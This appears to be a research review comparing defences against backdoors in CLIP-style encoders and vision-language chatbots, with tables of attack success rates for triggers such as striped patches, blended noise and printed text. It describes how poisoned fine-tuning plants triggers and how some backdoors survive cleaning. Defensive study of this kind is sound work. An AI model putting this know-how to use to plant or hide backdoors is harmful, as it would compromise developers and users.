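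To test whether the trigger vector transfers between models, the researchers estimated it on a model poisoned with ImageNet data and subtracted it from a model trained on SUN397, a set of scene photos, in which the same patch led to a different label. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 91.20% to 0.99%, and accuracy fell from 74.76% to 69.29%. If the vector held only a link from the patch to one label, subtracting it should have had little effect on the second model's backdoor. The vector seems to hold something about recognising the patch itself, which sounds more like a feature, though one that can be removed with a fairly small loss of accuracy.

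The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers added the backdoor after OpenAI had already trained the models with the image-text contrastive loss. They also tested one image encoder trained with DINO, a self-supervised method that uses no text. Subtraction lowered the ASR to about 0.1% or less for all three triggers, at a relative loss of 6–7% for the blended and warped ones. But DINO's self-supervised training included no triggers, because the researchers poisoned the encoder later, using labelled images. The result shows that a backdoor can be separable in an encoder with self-supervised features, but it doesn't test whether self-supervision on triggered images makes the trigger into a feature.

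### Hijacked directions in larger models

Yang, Zhou and colleagues found something similar in chatbots that accept pictures (*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, 2026). These chatbots have an image encoder, a language model and a small adapter that translates between them. They poisoned the adapters of two models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, so that any picture with the trigger produced a fixed phrase.

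Yang and colleagues then looked at how poisoned fine-tuning had changed each weight matrix. They used singular value decomposition, which breaks such a change into separate directions and ranks them by size, and compared the top directions with those from fine-tuning on clean data. Most were within 30 degrees of a clean direction, but one was more than 70 degrees away in each of the six attacks. The changes were nearly identical in overall size, so the backdoor had redirected part of the update without making it larger. The researchers call this "direction hijacking".

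To remove the backdoor, they subtract whatever part of the change lies along the hijacked directions:

$$W_{\text{purified}} = W_{\text{poisoned}} - \Delta W\, D D^{\top}$$

$\Delta W$ is the change that fine-tuning made to the matrix, and the columns of $D$ are the hijacked directions. The ASR fell to 0% for every attack on both models, usually with little or no loss of quality.

In the reverse experiment, Yang and colleagues kept only the hijacked directions and discarded the rest of the change, and the ASR was low. So although the backdoor needs those directions, it must also use directions that serve the ordinary task.

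This seems to conflict with the low error in Abdelraheem and colleagues' test, which implies that the trigger part can produce the backdoor without the rest. But the two methods define the trigger part differently. A trigger vector comes from training on triggered images, so it can include everything the backdoor uses, while hijacked directions by definition exclude whatever looks like clean fine-tuning. A backdoor could therefore have one part that is unique to it and another that it shares with clean fine-tuning, and removing the unique part would be enough to disable it.

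A backdoor apparently can't work without some change outside the clean directions. Yang and colleagues trained backdoors with a penalty on any such change. With a weak penalty, the backdoor worked, but the defence still removed it after they lowered the threshold for counting an angle as hijacked to 20 degrees. With a strong penalty, the backdoor failed even without the defence.

The method also worked on image encoders. For a poisoned CLIP ViT-L/14 used as an ImageNet classifier, it lowered the ASR from 95.29% to 0% with no loss of accuracy. However, all of these backdoors came from fine-tuning, and the study didn't compare pretraining recipes. The method also can't be applied directly to a model trained from scratch on poisoned data, because it needs the clean weights from before the poisoning.

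### Entanglement in self-supervised encoders

The best evidence for the feature hypothesis comes from models other than CLIP. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) compared training objectives by training small image encoders on poisoned data, some with labels and some with one of three self-supervised methods (SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo). They then tested whether triggered images mix with clean images of the target class in feature space.

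They take a clean image of the target class, find its nearest neighbours among the embeddings of a balanced sample, and count how many carry the trigger. With labelled training, triggered images were no more common among the neighbours than images of any unrelated class. With self-supervision, they were much more common. For MoCo on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they made up about 31% of the neighbours, compared with about 1% in an even mix. That was as large a share as images of the target class.

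This affected how well fine-pruning, a defence that deletes neurons that barely activate on clean images, removed the backdoor. In a model trained with labels, deleting about 240 neurons brought the ASR to zero with an acceptable loss of accuracy. In the self-supervised model, ASR and accuracy fell together, and the defence had to delete almost every neuron to stop the trigger from working. This looks much like what happened with Verma and colleagues' combined-loss models.

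Li and colleagues attribute the mixing to the lack of labels. Without a label linking triggered images to the target class, the trigger has to tie the poisoned images to one another while their ordinary content ties them to the class. If so, a strong enough trigger should overwhelm the content and spoil the attack. This happened with MoCo, where the ASR rose from 9.7% to 64.3% as the patch grew from size 1 to 10, then fell to 0.8% at size 20. With labelled training, a larger patch only strengthened the attack.

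In CLIP, the caption links a triggered image to the target class, so a triggered picture of a truck need not have anything in common with bananas. Li and colleagues also put triggers only on images of the target class, whereas the main attacks on CLIP put them on pictures of all kinds. The closest CLIP equivalent is the label-consistent attack. If this sort of mixing explained why combined-loss models are hard to clean, that attack should have been the hardest to remove. But Verma and colleagues' combined-loss model lost much less accuracy when cleaned after that attack than after the ordinary one. A finer search may account for some of the difference, but the result is the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

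Even the self-supervised backdoors were partly separable. A different pruning method, which uses only the weights and deletes the channels that could amplify an input most, lowered the ASR to 14.3% and left accuracy at 80.4%. This method worked over a much narrower range of settings than it did in the model trained with labels. So the failure of fine-pruning shows that the backdoor is hard to find using clean images, not that it can't be separated.

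### How a separable backdoor can be costly to clean

The difficulty of cleaning seems to favour the feature hypothesis, and the ease of subtraction seems to favour the link hypothesis. The two findings are compatible because subtraction uses triggered examples to identify what to remove, while CleanCLIP uses none.

A simple picture shows how much this could matter. Suppose that disabling the backdoor takes a move of length $d$ in one particular direction, and that cleaning moves the parameters in a straight line at an angle $\varphi$ to it. By the time the backdoor is gone, the parameters have also moved sideways by

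$$d\,\tan\varphi$$

At 45 degrees the sideways movement equals $d$. At 84 degrees it is nearly ten times as large, and at 89 degrees about 57 times. Sideways movement can damage the model's other abilities, although training on good captions repairs some of the damage. Even if a backdoor lies along a single, perfectly separate direction, removing it with updates poorly aligned with that direction could still do a lot of damage.

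Abdelraheem and colleagues' comparison on the same poisoned models supports this. Fine-tuning the smaller model left its accuracy between 51.0% and 51.8% for all three triggers, with or without the self-supervised loss. If accuracy had dropped because the backdoor was entangled with useful features, the drop should have varied with the trigger and with how much of the backdoor the training removed. It seems much more likely that the drop came from fine-tuning a good model on CC3M at that learning rate. Gradient ascent, a fairly crude method that trains the model to get triggered examples wrong, kept accuracy at about 60% for the patch trigger and lowered the ASR to 7.95%. Knowing the trigger seems to matter more than using a sophisticated method.

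Yang and colleagues found an even sharper contrast between clean fine-tuning and removing the hijacked directions. Clean fine-tuning of a poisoned Qwen3-VL on a question-answering task lowered the ASR of a blended backdoor from 97.46% to 0.20%, but the score for correct answers fell from 83.56 to 8.66. Removing the hijacked directions from the same poisoned model lowered the ASR to 0% and left the score at 86.00. So the backdoor could be separated from the model's abilities, although the first result alone might have suggested otherwise.

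So the 45% loss in Verma and colleagues' CC6M model can't establish the feature hypothesis. Their combined-loss backdoor might be as separable as any other, and CleanCLIP's updates might have targeted it less well because the model had already trained on the self-supervised loss. The failure of deep clustering, a loss new to that model, is weak evidence against this explanation, but deep clustering was also applied without knowledge of the trigger.

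The results on separable weights can't rule out the feature hypothesis, because they all concern backdoors added after the encoder had learned its basic features. A trigger present from the start of training may be more deeply built into those features. There is weak evidence for this from further contrastive training, which barely affected the BadNet backdoor in Bansal and colleagues' models, poisoned from scratch, but cut the ASR to 13.72% in Abdelraheem and colleagues' ViT-B/32, poisoned by fine-tuning. However, Abdelraheem and colleagues cleaned their model at ten times the learning rate they used to poison it, which may explain much of the difference.

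Verma and colleagues' two poisoned copies of the public CLIP model may be the most important test for self-supervision. Both copies learned their backdoors late, but removing the one learned with the combined loss reduced accuracy about twice as much. Learning a backdoor late is therefore not enough to ensure that CleanCLIP can remove it with little loss of accuracy. Nobody has reported whether subtraction would do better on the combined-loss copy.

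### Experiments that would decide between the hypotheses

The easiest experiment is to measure the distance between the embeddings of clean images and their triggered copies in both kinds of model, before and after cleaning. Each pretraining recipe needs its own unpoisoned model as a baseline, since self-supervised pretraining may already teach an encoder to ignore noise. If the feature hypothesis is right, the combined-loss model should still place triggered images far from their originals when its ASR reaches 5%, or bring them closer only as its accuracy falls.

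Distance alone could mislead, as the 0.71 after supervised fine-tuning shows. A researcher should also average the embedding shift that the trigger causes across several hundred images, then measure the cosine similarity between that average and the embedding of "a photo of a banana". A large shift that no longer points towards the caption would mean that cleaning had broken the trigger's link to the caption but left the trigger feature in the model.

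Cleaning one encoder while freezing the other would show where the accuracy loss comes from. This takes only a small change to CleanCLIP, because its self-supervised loss has separate halves for images and text. With the text encoder frozen, the caption embeddings would stay fixed and the image encoder would align to them. If the combined-loss model still lost nearly half of its accuracy, cleaning was probably damaging the image features. If it lost much less, ordinary CleanCLIP was probably misaligning the two encoders.

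The two copies of the public model allow a simpler check that requires no training. OpenAI's original text encoder should still work with a lightly fine-tuned image encoder, so a researcher could pair it with each copy's poisoned image encoder and measure the ASR, then do the same with OpenAI's original image encoder and each copy's poisoned text encoder. A backdoor in the image encoder would survive the first pairing but not the second. If the results differed between the two copies, that would mean self-supervision had changed which encoder holds the backdoor.

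The most decisive experiment would apply the same weight-space analysis to both kinds of model. A researcher could estimate a trigger vector for each of the two public copies, using the same triggered pairs and the same loss, then subtract it until the ASR reaches 5% and compare how much accuracy each copy loses. The hijacked directions can also be measured in these copies, because their clean starting weights are public. The models that Verma and colleagues trained from scratch have no clean starting point, but subtraction doesn't need one, so the comparison could also include the CC6M pair.

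If subtraction lowers accuracy by only a few per cent in both CC6M models, that would be strong evidence against the feature hypothesis, and the 45% loss reflects how CleanCLIP searches. If it lowers accuracy far more in the combined-loss model, that would be the first direct evidence that self-supervision ties the trigger to useful features. A poor estimate of the trigger vector could also cause the larger drop, so it would be worth repeating the subtraction with several sets of triggered pairs before attributing the drop to self-supervision.

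## Have later cleaning methods been tested on more than one pretraining recipe?

Researchers have barely tested later cleaning methods on more than one pretraining recipe. They have tested most of these methods on OpenAI's public CLIP model, which was pretrained with the contrastive loss alone, and have usually planted the backdoor by fine-tuning. One group also tried SigLIP, and another tried encoders trained by self-supervision without any text. No later work seems to have cleaned a model pretrained with the combined loss, the recipe that gave CleanCLIP trouble, or responded to Verma and colleagues.

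Several of the newer methods do much better than CleanCLIP on the models their developers tested, but nobody seems to have checked whether they also work on combined-loss models.

### Perturb and Recover

Singh and colleagues think CleanCLIP removes backdoors only by moving the model away from where it started. Their own method, Perturb and Recover (PAR), deliberately pushes the embeddings away from those of the poisoned model, while the contrastive loss on trusted pairs restores accuracy.

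PAR keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned model and measures how far the embeddings have moved from it. For the images in a batch, the average distance is

$$S_{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert x_j - x_j^{P}\rVert_2^2 = 2-\frac{2}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos(x_j,x_j^{P})$$

where $x_j^{P}$ is the frozen copy's embedding of image $j$. $S_{\text{text}}$ is the same quantity for captions. The full loss is

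$$L_{\text{PAR}} = L_{\text{image-text}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{1}[S_{\text{image}}\le\kappa]\,S_{\text{image}}+\mathbb{1}[S_{\text{text}}\le\kappa]\,S_{\text{text}}\Big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Moving an encoder away from its poisoned state lowers the loss until the distance passes the threshold $\kappa$. After that, only the contrastive loss affects that encoder, unless the distance falls below $\kappa$ again on a later batch.

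For CLIP models the threshold is 2.15, which corresponds to an average cosine of about −0.08 between a picture's old and new embeddings, so the two are nearly orthogonal. In a cleaning run that Singh and colleagues plotted, the contrastive loss rose quickly as the model moved away from its original embeddings, then fell as the model recovered. The ASR dropped during both phases.

A large distance from the poisoned model doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is gone, though. CLIP's predictions depend only on the angles between image and text embeddings. If training reversed every embedding in both encoders, the distance would reach its maximum of 4, but accuracy and ASR would stay exactly the same. The fall in ASR shows that fine-tuning doesn't just do this, but the loss doesn't rule it out. We therefore need experiments to find out how well PAR works on a given kind of model.

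### How much depends on the trigger

Singh and colleagues poisoned public CLIP models by fine-tuning them with the contrastive loss on 400,000 pairs, 2,000 of which carried a trigger. They then cleaned the models with 250,000 other pairs. They chose $\kappa$ so that PAR matched CleanCLIP's accuracy on a ResNet-50 poisoned with a striped patch, and kept that value for the other CLIP models.

The comparison between the two methods is fairly even because both left the models with similar accuracy. With either method, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 57–59% to about 53–54%, and the smaller vision transformer's fell from 59–60% to 54–56%.

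| Trigger | ResNet-50, CleanCLIP | ResNet-50, PAR | ViT-B/32, CleanCLIP | ViT-B/32, PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch (BadNet) | 14.5 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| Striped patch | 62.3 | 42.4 | 86.8 | 50.1 |
| Blended noise | 19.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Blended stripes | 61.8 | 0.1 | 15.2 | 0.1 |
| Blended triangles | 48.7 | 10.3 | 91.4 | 15.9 |
| Printed text | 42.4 | 18.1 | 62.9 | 37.3 |
| BadCLIP patch | 40.1 | 30.4 | 19.6 | 18.2 |

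*ASR after cleaning, in per cent, from Singh and colleagues.*

PAR beats CleanCLIP in every row, often by a wide margin. However, it cleaned only two of these seven ResNet-50 models and three of the seven vision transformers by the 5% standard of Verma and colleagues. A striped patch still worked on about half of the images after PAR was applied to the vision transformer.

How well CleanCLIP removes a structured trigger also depends on the encoder, even when the pretraining loss stays the same. Blended stripes were among its worst cases on the ResNet-50 but fairly easy to remove on the vision transformer. Triangles were harder to remove on the vision transformer (91.4%) than on the ResNet-50 (48.7%).

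The target label also affects the results. With a striped patch on the ResNet-50, CleanCLIP left an ASR of 62.3% for "banana", 37.7% for "refrigerator" and 72.9% for "strawberry". PAR left 42.4%, 34.4% and 28.8%, respectively. PAR's advantage therefore ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, even though the trigger and the defences stayed the same.

PAR seems slightly biased towards specific triggers, although Singh and colleagues present it as a defence without such a bias. It avoids heavy distortions, but it adds random noise to some of the trusted images and cuts small patches out of others. The ASR for blended stripes was 18.7% with only the cut-outs, 0.2% with only the noise, and 0.1% with both. Perhaps the noise obscures faint stripes, much as CleanCLIP's distortions seem to help against noise triggers. PAR does worse against printed text and striped patches, which are harder to obscure.

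Part of PAR's advantage also comes from its learning rate, which starts high and falls quickly. When Singh and colleagues gave PAR the same kind of schedule as CleanCLIP, its ASR rose from 0.1% to 25.4% for blended stripes and from 42.4% to 51.5% for the striped patch. They call this effect small, which is hard to accept for blended stripes (although accuracy also rose, from 53.5% to 55.1%). PAR still did better than CleanCLIP on the same schedule, so the new loss helps too.

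### What PAR costs

Most of the accuracy lost under PAR seems unrelated to the backdoor. When Singh and colleagues ran PAR on an unpoisoned ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 54.3%, a relative loss of 9%. The poisoned ResNet-50 models lost 6–9%. Verma and colleagues' experiments did not include this control.

PAR can still weaken a backdoor when the trusted data contains a few poisoned pairs. With 50 triggered images among the 250,000, it lowered the ASR for blended stripes from 95.6% to 10.7%, though accuracy ended at 50.8%. Verma and colleagues' contrastive-only models still had an ASR of 30–50% after CleanCLIP, even though a smaller share of the cleaning data was poisoned. The triggers and models differ, so this comparison only weakly suggests that PAR handles poisoned pairs better than CleanCLIP.

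A defender without trusted photos can use computer-generated ones. Singh and colleagues cleaned a ViT-B/32 with 500,000 artificial images and captions, and the ASR of the striped patch fell to 3.7%, compared with 50.1% when they used real pairs. But accuracy also ended lower, at 48.0% instead of 54.4%. The lower ASR may come from giving up more accuracy, so it isn't clear that artificial data are better at removing backdoors.

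A low ASR on ImageNet can also be misleading. Singh and colleagues tested the same models on retrieval, where the model ranks a large set of captions for each picture, and counted an attack as successful if the target caption appeared in the top five. With the ViT-B/32, PAR reduced the triangle trigger's ASR on ImageNet to 15.9%, but in retrieval the trigger still worked on 91.5% of images. Reaching the top five is easier than ranking first, but a gap that large suggests that the trigger still pulled images towards the target caption, though no longer strongly enough to put it first among ImageNet's thousand class names.

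### Is SigLIP a different recipe?

Singh and colleagues varied the model more than most. They tested PAR on the larger ViT-L/14, where it completely removed the backdoor triggered by a striped patch and lowered the ASR of the one triggered by printed text from 99.3% to 17.0%. CleanCLIP left both ASRs above 83%. But this time PAR also had lower accuracy, at about 65–66%, against 69% for CleanCLIP and 74% before cleaning, so some of its advantage came from giving up more accuracy.

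They also poisoned and cleaned SigLIP, which does have a different pretraining loss. CLIP's contrastive loss makes the captions in a batch compete for each image. SigLIP's loss treats every possible pairing as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$L_{\text{SigLIP}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-z_{jk}(a\langle x_j,y_k\rangle+b)\big)}$$

Here $z_{jk}$ is 1 if caption $k$ belongs to image $j$ and −1 if it doesn't, and training adjusts the numbers $a$ and $b$. The loss still compares images only with texts, never with altered copies of themselves, so it doesn't reward the encoder for recognising a trigger in two versions of the same picture. SigLIP therefore changes the form of the contrastive loss without adding self-supervision, and a cleaning method's success on it would be weak evidence that the method works on combined-loss models.

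PAR only partly removed the backdoors from SigLIP, lowering the attack success rate from 99.8% to 36.6% for the striped patch and from 99.4% to 30.9% for printed text. CleanCLIP lowered the rates to 56.8% and 87.6%, respectively. Singh and colleagues raised PAR's threshold to 3.4 for SigLIP without searching for the best value, so PAR might remove more with better tuning.

The one model they poisoned from scratch is closer to Verma and colleagues' experiments. They trained it on a million CC3M pairs in the setup of SafeCLIP, a defence applied during pretraining. PAR lowered the ASR of blended noise from 91.3% to 0.0%, while accuracy rose slightly, from 5.9% to 6.1%. This is encouraging because the backdoor was there from the start. But accuracy was already so low that cleaning had little to damage, and blended noise is the trigger that PAR removes most easily. They don't state which losses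 they used to train the model.

### Finding the trigger first

PAR pushes the model away from its old state without locating the backdoor. InverTune, a defence by Sun and colleagues, first tries to identify what the attacker did, then retrains only the neurons most sensitive to the trigger.

It begins by looking for the target label. The defender computes a single small change to the pixels that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible, without aiming at any particular class. In a backdoored model, the easiest wrong answer tends to be the attacker's target. InverTune therefore picks the class whose share of the predictions grows most:

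$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\big[P_{\text{perturbed}}(y)-P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big]$$

When the BadCLIP attack targeted "mushroom", the share of images classified as mushrooms rose by 97 percentage points. The signal was less clear with a warped trigger, where "mushroom" rose by 26.4 points and "agaric", a kind of mushroom, rose by 26.0.

InverTune then builds a substitute trigger, made of a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$ that determines where the pattern covers the image $x$:

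$$\tilde{x} = m\odot t+(1-m)\odot x$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The search looks for a small, inconspicuous pattern that moves images towards the target caption. The substitute patterns worked on 76–91% of images, nearly as well as the originals, although some looked quite different. The defender can then use the substitute to find the neurons to retrain.

Sun and colleagues tested six attacks on the public ResNet-50 model, and the ASR fell to about 1% or less each time. They also tested BadCLIP on three other encoders, where the defense worked similarly well. The relative loss of accuracy was about 6% for a larger ResNet and 10% for two vision transformers. On an unpoisoned ResNet-50, InverTune lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, compared with about five for PAR. Knowing what to remove seems to preserve much of the accuracy, as it did when Abdelraheem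 and colleagues subtracted a trigger vector.

InverTune depends heavily on identifying the right label. When Sun and colleagues gave it "agaric" instead of "mushroom", the ASR still fell to about 1%. The ASR stayed at 49% with the third-ranked label, "maillot", and at 79% with a randomly chosen one, "bee". The method searches a list of 1,000 ImageNet classes, but an attacker can choose any caption. Sun and colleagues expect a related class to be close enough when the real target isn't on the list. That seems plausible for a target like "mushroom", but less so for a brand name or a person.

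*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) also reconstructs a trigger and uses it to remove the backdoor. It trains on images that carry the reconstructed trigger, paired with their correct labels, which brings the ASR below 10%. It tests the method on CLIP models already adapted with prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged.

### Leaving the weights frozen

Prompt tuning keeps the model's own parameters fixed and trains a few extra vectors that the model processes along with its input. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) use it for cleaning in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*. They add the vectors to the later layers of the image encoder and train them on a small set of labelled images. The added vectors equal 0.27% of CLIP's parameters.

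Training minimises an ordinary classification loss plus the cosine similarity between the new features and those of the poisoned model. This is similar to PAR. The similarity term moves the model away from its old features, while the classification loss keeps the ones that help to recognise the classes. Ordinary prompt tuning, which lacks the similarity term, didn't remove the backdoor.

Zhang and colleagues poisoned the public CLIP model by fine-tuning it on 500,000 pairs, with six kinds of trigger. Their cleaning method lowered the attack success rate to 0.11% or less for five of the triggers and to 2.76% for the sixth, BadCLIP. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

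That comparison slightly favors the method because the method trains on labelled examples of the same ImageNet classes used in the test, while PAR and CleanCLIP train on web captions. The resulting model is also narrower, since it is tuned for a particular set of classes. The backdoor remains in the frozen weights, so removing the added vectors restores it.

Zhang and colleagues also have a theory about pretraining. They measure how much a small change $\delta$ to an image moves its embedding:

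$$\text{PR}(x,\delta)=\cos\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)$$

Zhang and colleagues call this perturbation resistivity, and treat a higher value as a sign that a model resists backdoors better. CLIP's deeper layers scored lower than those of a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet labels. They attribute the lower scores to CLIP's huge, noisy training set, which they say teaches the encoder many features irrelevant to the task. But the two models also differ in their losses and in whether they were trained with labels, so the comparison can't show that the data caused the difference.

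The theory does not fit easily with Verma and colleagues' results. Self-supervision should raise this score, at least for changes similar to those it trains on, yet the models trained with the combined loss were harder to clean. How well a model resists a trigger may be a different property from how easily it can be cleaned.

Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Antidote*, learn a text prompt for each class. These prompts can only move the class descriptions so that a triggered image is no longer closest to the target class. They don't change how the image encoder responds to a trigger. Because it relies on class descriptions, this is another defence for a fixed list of classes.

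### Two tests outside the usual recipe

*Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) checks the poisoned CLIP model against a separate segmentation model, which divides a picture into the objects it contains. Disagreements between the two help identify the trigger and the affected labels, so the defender can fine-tune on a small, targeted set of examples.

Its CLIP model is a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on CC3M, like those of Bansal and colleagues, and the target label is "umbrella". The triggers include visible patches and the warping attack. This setup is closer to Verma and colleagues' main experiments than a fine-tuned public model would be, but it follows the original CleanCLIP design and does not include a comparison with a model pretrained on the combined loss.

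*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) tests its defence on models trained with a greater variety of objectives. The defence uses the fact that a network's neurons can be reordered without changing what the network computes. The experiments cover a CLIP model and image encoders trained with SimCLR, whose loss is much like the image half of the unimodal self-supervised loss.

The defence lowered the CLIP model's attack success rate on a set of traffic-sign photos from 99.4% to 2.0%, but zero-shot accuracy fell from 29.9% to 17.2%, a relative loss of 42%. With a linear classifier on top of the encoder, accuracy fell less, from 82.4% to 72.4%. The paper attributes the loss of accuracy to the trusted data, which contained few pictures resembling traffic signs.

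These experiments come closest to covering both halves of the combined loss, but each half was used to train a different model. The attack, BadEncoder, also modifies an image encoder that has already learned its features. The experiments therefore don't show what happens when one model learns a trigger from both losses at once.

### The recipes side by side

| Defence | Model and pretraining loss | How the backdoor got in | Trigger | Before | After |
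|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAR | CLIP ResNet-50, contrastive | Contrastive fine-tuning | Striped patch | 57.6 / 99.8 | 53.0 / 42.4 |
| PAR | CLIP ViT-B/32, contrastive | Contrastive fine-tuning | Striped patch | 59.8 / 99.1 | 54.4 / 50.1 |
| PAR | CLIP ViT-L/14, contrastive | Contrastive fine-tuning | Striped patch | 73.5 / 100 | 65.8 / 0.0 |
| PAR | SigLIP ViT-B/16, yes-or-no contrastive | Fine-tuning | Striped patch | 74.8 / 99.8 | 70.1 / 36.6 |
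| PAR | Small CLIP model, losses not stated | Training from scratch | Blended noise | 5.9 / 91.3 | 6.1 / 0.0 |
| InverTune | CLIP ResNet-50, contrastive | Fine-tuning | BadCLIP patch | 58.3 / 98.4 | 55.3 / 0.5 |
| InverTune | CLIP ResNet-50, contrastive | Fine-tuning the image encoder without captions | White patch (BadEncoder) | 53.1 / 80.1 | 55.8 / 1.0 |
| InverTune | CLIP ViT-B/16, contrastive | Fine-tuning | BadCLIP patch | 66.8 / 99.9 | 59.8 / 0.1 |
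| Visual prompts | CLIP vision transformer, contrastive | Fine-tuning | Noise patch | 63.0 / 82.7 | 62.8 / 0.05 |
| Visual prompts | CLIP vision transformer, contrastive | Fine-tuning | BadCLIP patch | 61.3 / 99.8 | 61.8 / 2.8 |
| Weight symmetry | CLIP, contrastive | Tampering with the image encoder | BadEncoder | 29.9 / 99.4 | 17.2 / 2.0 |

*Zero-shot accuracy / ASR, in per cent, from Singh and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and* Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry. *The last row is for traffic signs and the others are for ImageNet.*

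The encoders and triggers vary a good deal, but the pretraining losses hardly vary, and no row has a model trained on both the contrastive and self-supervised losses. Sun and colleagues mention SLIP, which adds self-supervision to CLIP, in their review of earlier models, but they test only CLIP because it is widely used.

The last column can't reliably rank the defences, because their tests used different trusted data and target labels. Results can vary widely even for the same defence against the same attack. Singh and colleagues report that CleanCLIP left BadCLIP with an ASR of 89.6% in tests by the attack's developers, but 40.1% with their own settings, at almost the same accuracy. Sun and colleagues got 75.2%.

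PAR's results vary just as much. Against BadCLIP on a ViT-B/32, Singh and colleagues report an ASR of 18.2% after cleaning, while Sun and colleagues report 76.4%. Sun and colleagues had cut PAR's starting learning rate by a factor of ten because they couldn't reproduce the published performance with their larger set of trusted pairs. PAR depends strongly on its schedule, so their result may be due more to the settings than to the method.

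Abdelraheem and colleagues ran CleanCLIP at its default settings, while Verma and colleagues tried dozens of learning rates. A defence that beats untuned CleanCLIP on a contrastive-only model may therefore not improve on the tuned CleanCLIP that performed poorly on combined-loss models.

### What an average over triggers can establish

Across the seven triggers that Singh and colleagues tested on both encoders, ASR averaged 41% on the ResNet-50 and 40% on the ViT-B/32 after CleanCLIP, compared with 15% and 17% after PAR. These averages are decent evidence that PAR generally beats CleanCLIP on public CLIP models, and that its advantage doesn't come from one lucky choice of trigger.

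An average over a fixed list of triggers is much less useful for predicting how well a defence will do against a real attacker, who chooses the trigger. CleanCLIP's average is almost identical for the two encoders, but blended triangles worked on about half of the images with one encoder and nine in ten with the other. A defender should care more about the worst result than the average, and even that covers only the triggers tested. InverTune's highest attack success rate in the six main tests was about 1%, but those tests included none of the structured triggers on which PAR did worst. Researchers have also reported attacks that are designed to survive cleaning and withstand many defences.

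The average says even less about a new pretraining recipe. Suppose that the ASR after cleaning has one part that depends on the recipe, with variance $\sigma_r^2$, and an independent part that depends on the trigger, with variance $\sigma_t^2$. If researchers test $n$ triggers on a single recipe and use the average to estimate how the defence does across recipes in general, the variance of their error is

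$$\sigma_r^2+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{n}$$

Testing more triggers shrinks only the second term. If both standard deviations were 20 percentage points (an invented figure), the typical error would be 28 points with one trigger, 21 with seven, and still 20 with a thousand. The size of $\sigma_r$ is known only for CleanCLIP, and only very roughly, but in that case the recipe mattered a lot.

The newer methods may do better than CleanCLIP on combined-loss models, because PAR, InverTune and visual prompts don't repeat the unimodal self-supervised loss already used in pretraining. If that repetition is the main reason CleanCLIP struggles, all three should work about as well on combined-loss models as on contrastive-only ones. If the backdoor in a combined-loss model instead shares more of its parameters with ordinary recognition, InverTune would have trouble finding neurons it could retrain safely, and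 PAR would lose more accuracy to reach the same ASR.

Running PAR and InverTune on Verma and colleagues' two poisoned copies of the public CLIP model, with the same trigger and the same search over settings, would give the first direct evidence on whether either method still works when the model learned its backdoor with self-supervision. The test wouldn't need much compute, because Verma and colleagues made the copies by fine-tuning, which takes far less compute than pretraining, and InverTune takes about two hours on a single graphics card.

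## Should developers leave self-supervision out of pretraining?

Developers who intend to clean a model with CleanCLIP have a decent reason to leave self-supervision out of pretraining. The reason is weaker for other developers, because self-supervision improves encoders in ways that zero-shot accuracy doesn't measure, and at least one defence uses it to stop a model from learning poisoned pairs.

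### The case for leaving it out

Verma and colleagues urge developers who train on web data to use the image-text contrastive loss alone. They accept that this may lower accuracy slightly, but think it's worth it because the developer can still clean the model later.

Leaving self-supervision out makes most sense as a precaution, because it makes the model more likely to stay accurate after cleaning. A developer may never learn that the data contained poisoned pairs. Pretraining again would be very expensive, while cleaning needs only a small trusted dataset and little compute.

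How much the insurance is worth depends on the chance $q$ that the developer will clean the model. With the accuracies of Verma and colleagues' CC3M models before and after cleaning, self-supervision gives the higher expected accuracy when

$$(1-q)\times 17.04 + q\times 14.16 > (1-q)\times 16.00 + q\times 16.49$$

This holds when $q$ is below about 0.31. A developer who cleans every model as a precaution should therefore leave self-supervision out, but one who never cleans gains nothing from leaving it out. Developers rarely see signs of a backdoor, so most will probably clean either almost all of their models or almost none.

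The threshold of 0.31 is rough. Verma and colleagues didn't clean their most accurate combined-loss model, so self-supervision's advantage on CC3M is at least one point, and a larger advantage would raise the threshold.

More seriously, the advice works best for one kind of model. For the vision transformer and the poisoned copy of the public CLIP model, contrastive-only training reduced but didn't eliminate the damage from cleaning. Verma and colleagues also say that contrastive-only training lets developers clean a model when the trusted data contain a few poisoned pairs. That seems overstated, since such pairs left much of the backdoor working even in the contrastive-only models.

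As a possible compromise, a developer could pretrain with the contrastive loss alone, save that checkpoint, and add self-supervision only for the last part of training. If they later suspected a backdoor, they could clean the saved checkpoint. This would require little more than storage, but they would lose whatever the last stage had added.

### Does self-supervision keep backdoors out?

Bansal and colleagues' full results for combined-loss pretraining show that self-supervision mostly doesn't prevent backdoors. If it did, it wouldn't matter much that it makes them harder to remove.

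| Attack | Accuracy, contrastive-only | Accuracy, combined-loss | ASR, contrastive-only | ASR, combined-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 19.06 | 16.62 | 99.94 | 90.72 |
| Blended | 18.33 | 18.51 | 99.45 | 99.16 |
| Warped (WaNet) | 18.83 | 16.92 | 99.17 | 88.42 |
| Label-consistent | 19.33 | 18.47 | 83.58 | 0.01 |

*Zero-shot accuracy and ASR before any cleaning, in per cent, from Bansal and colleagues.*

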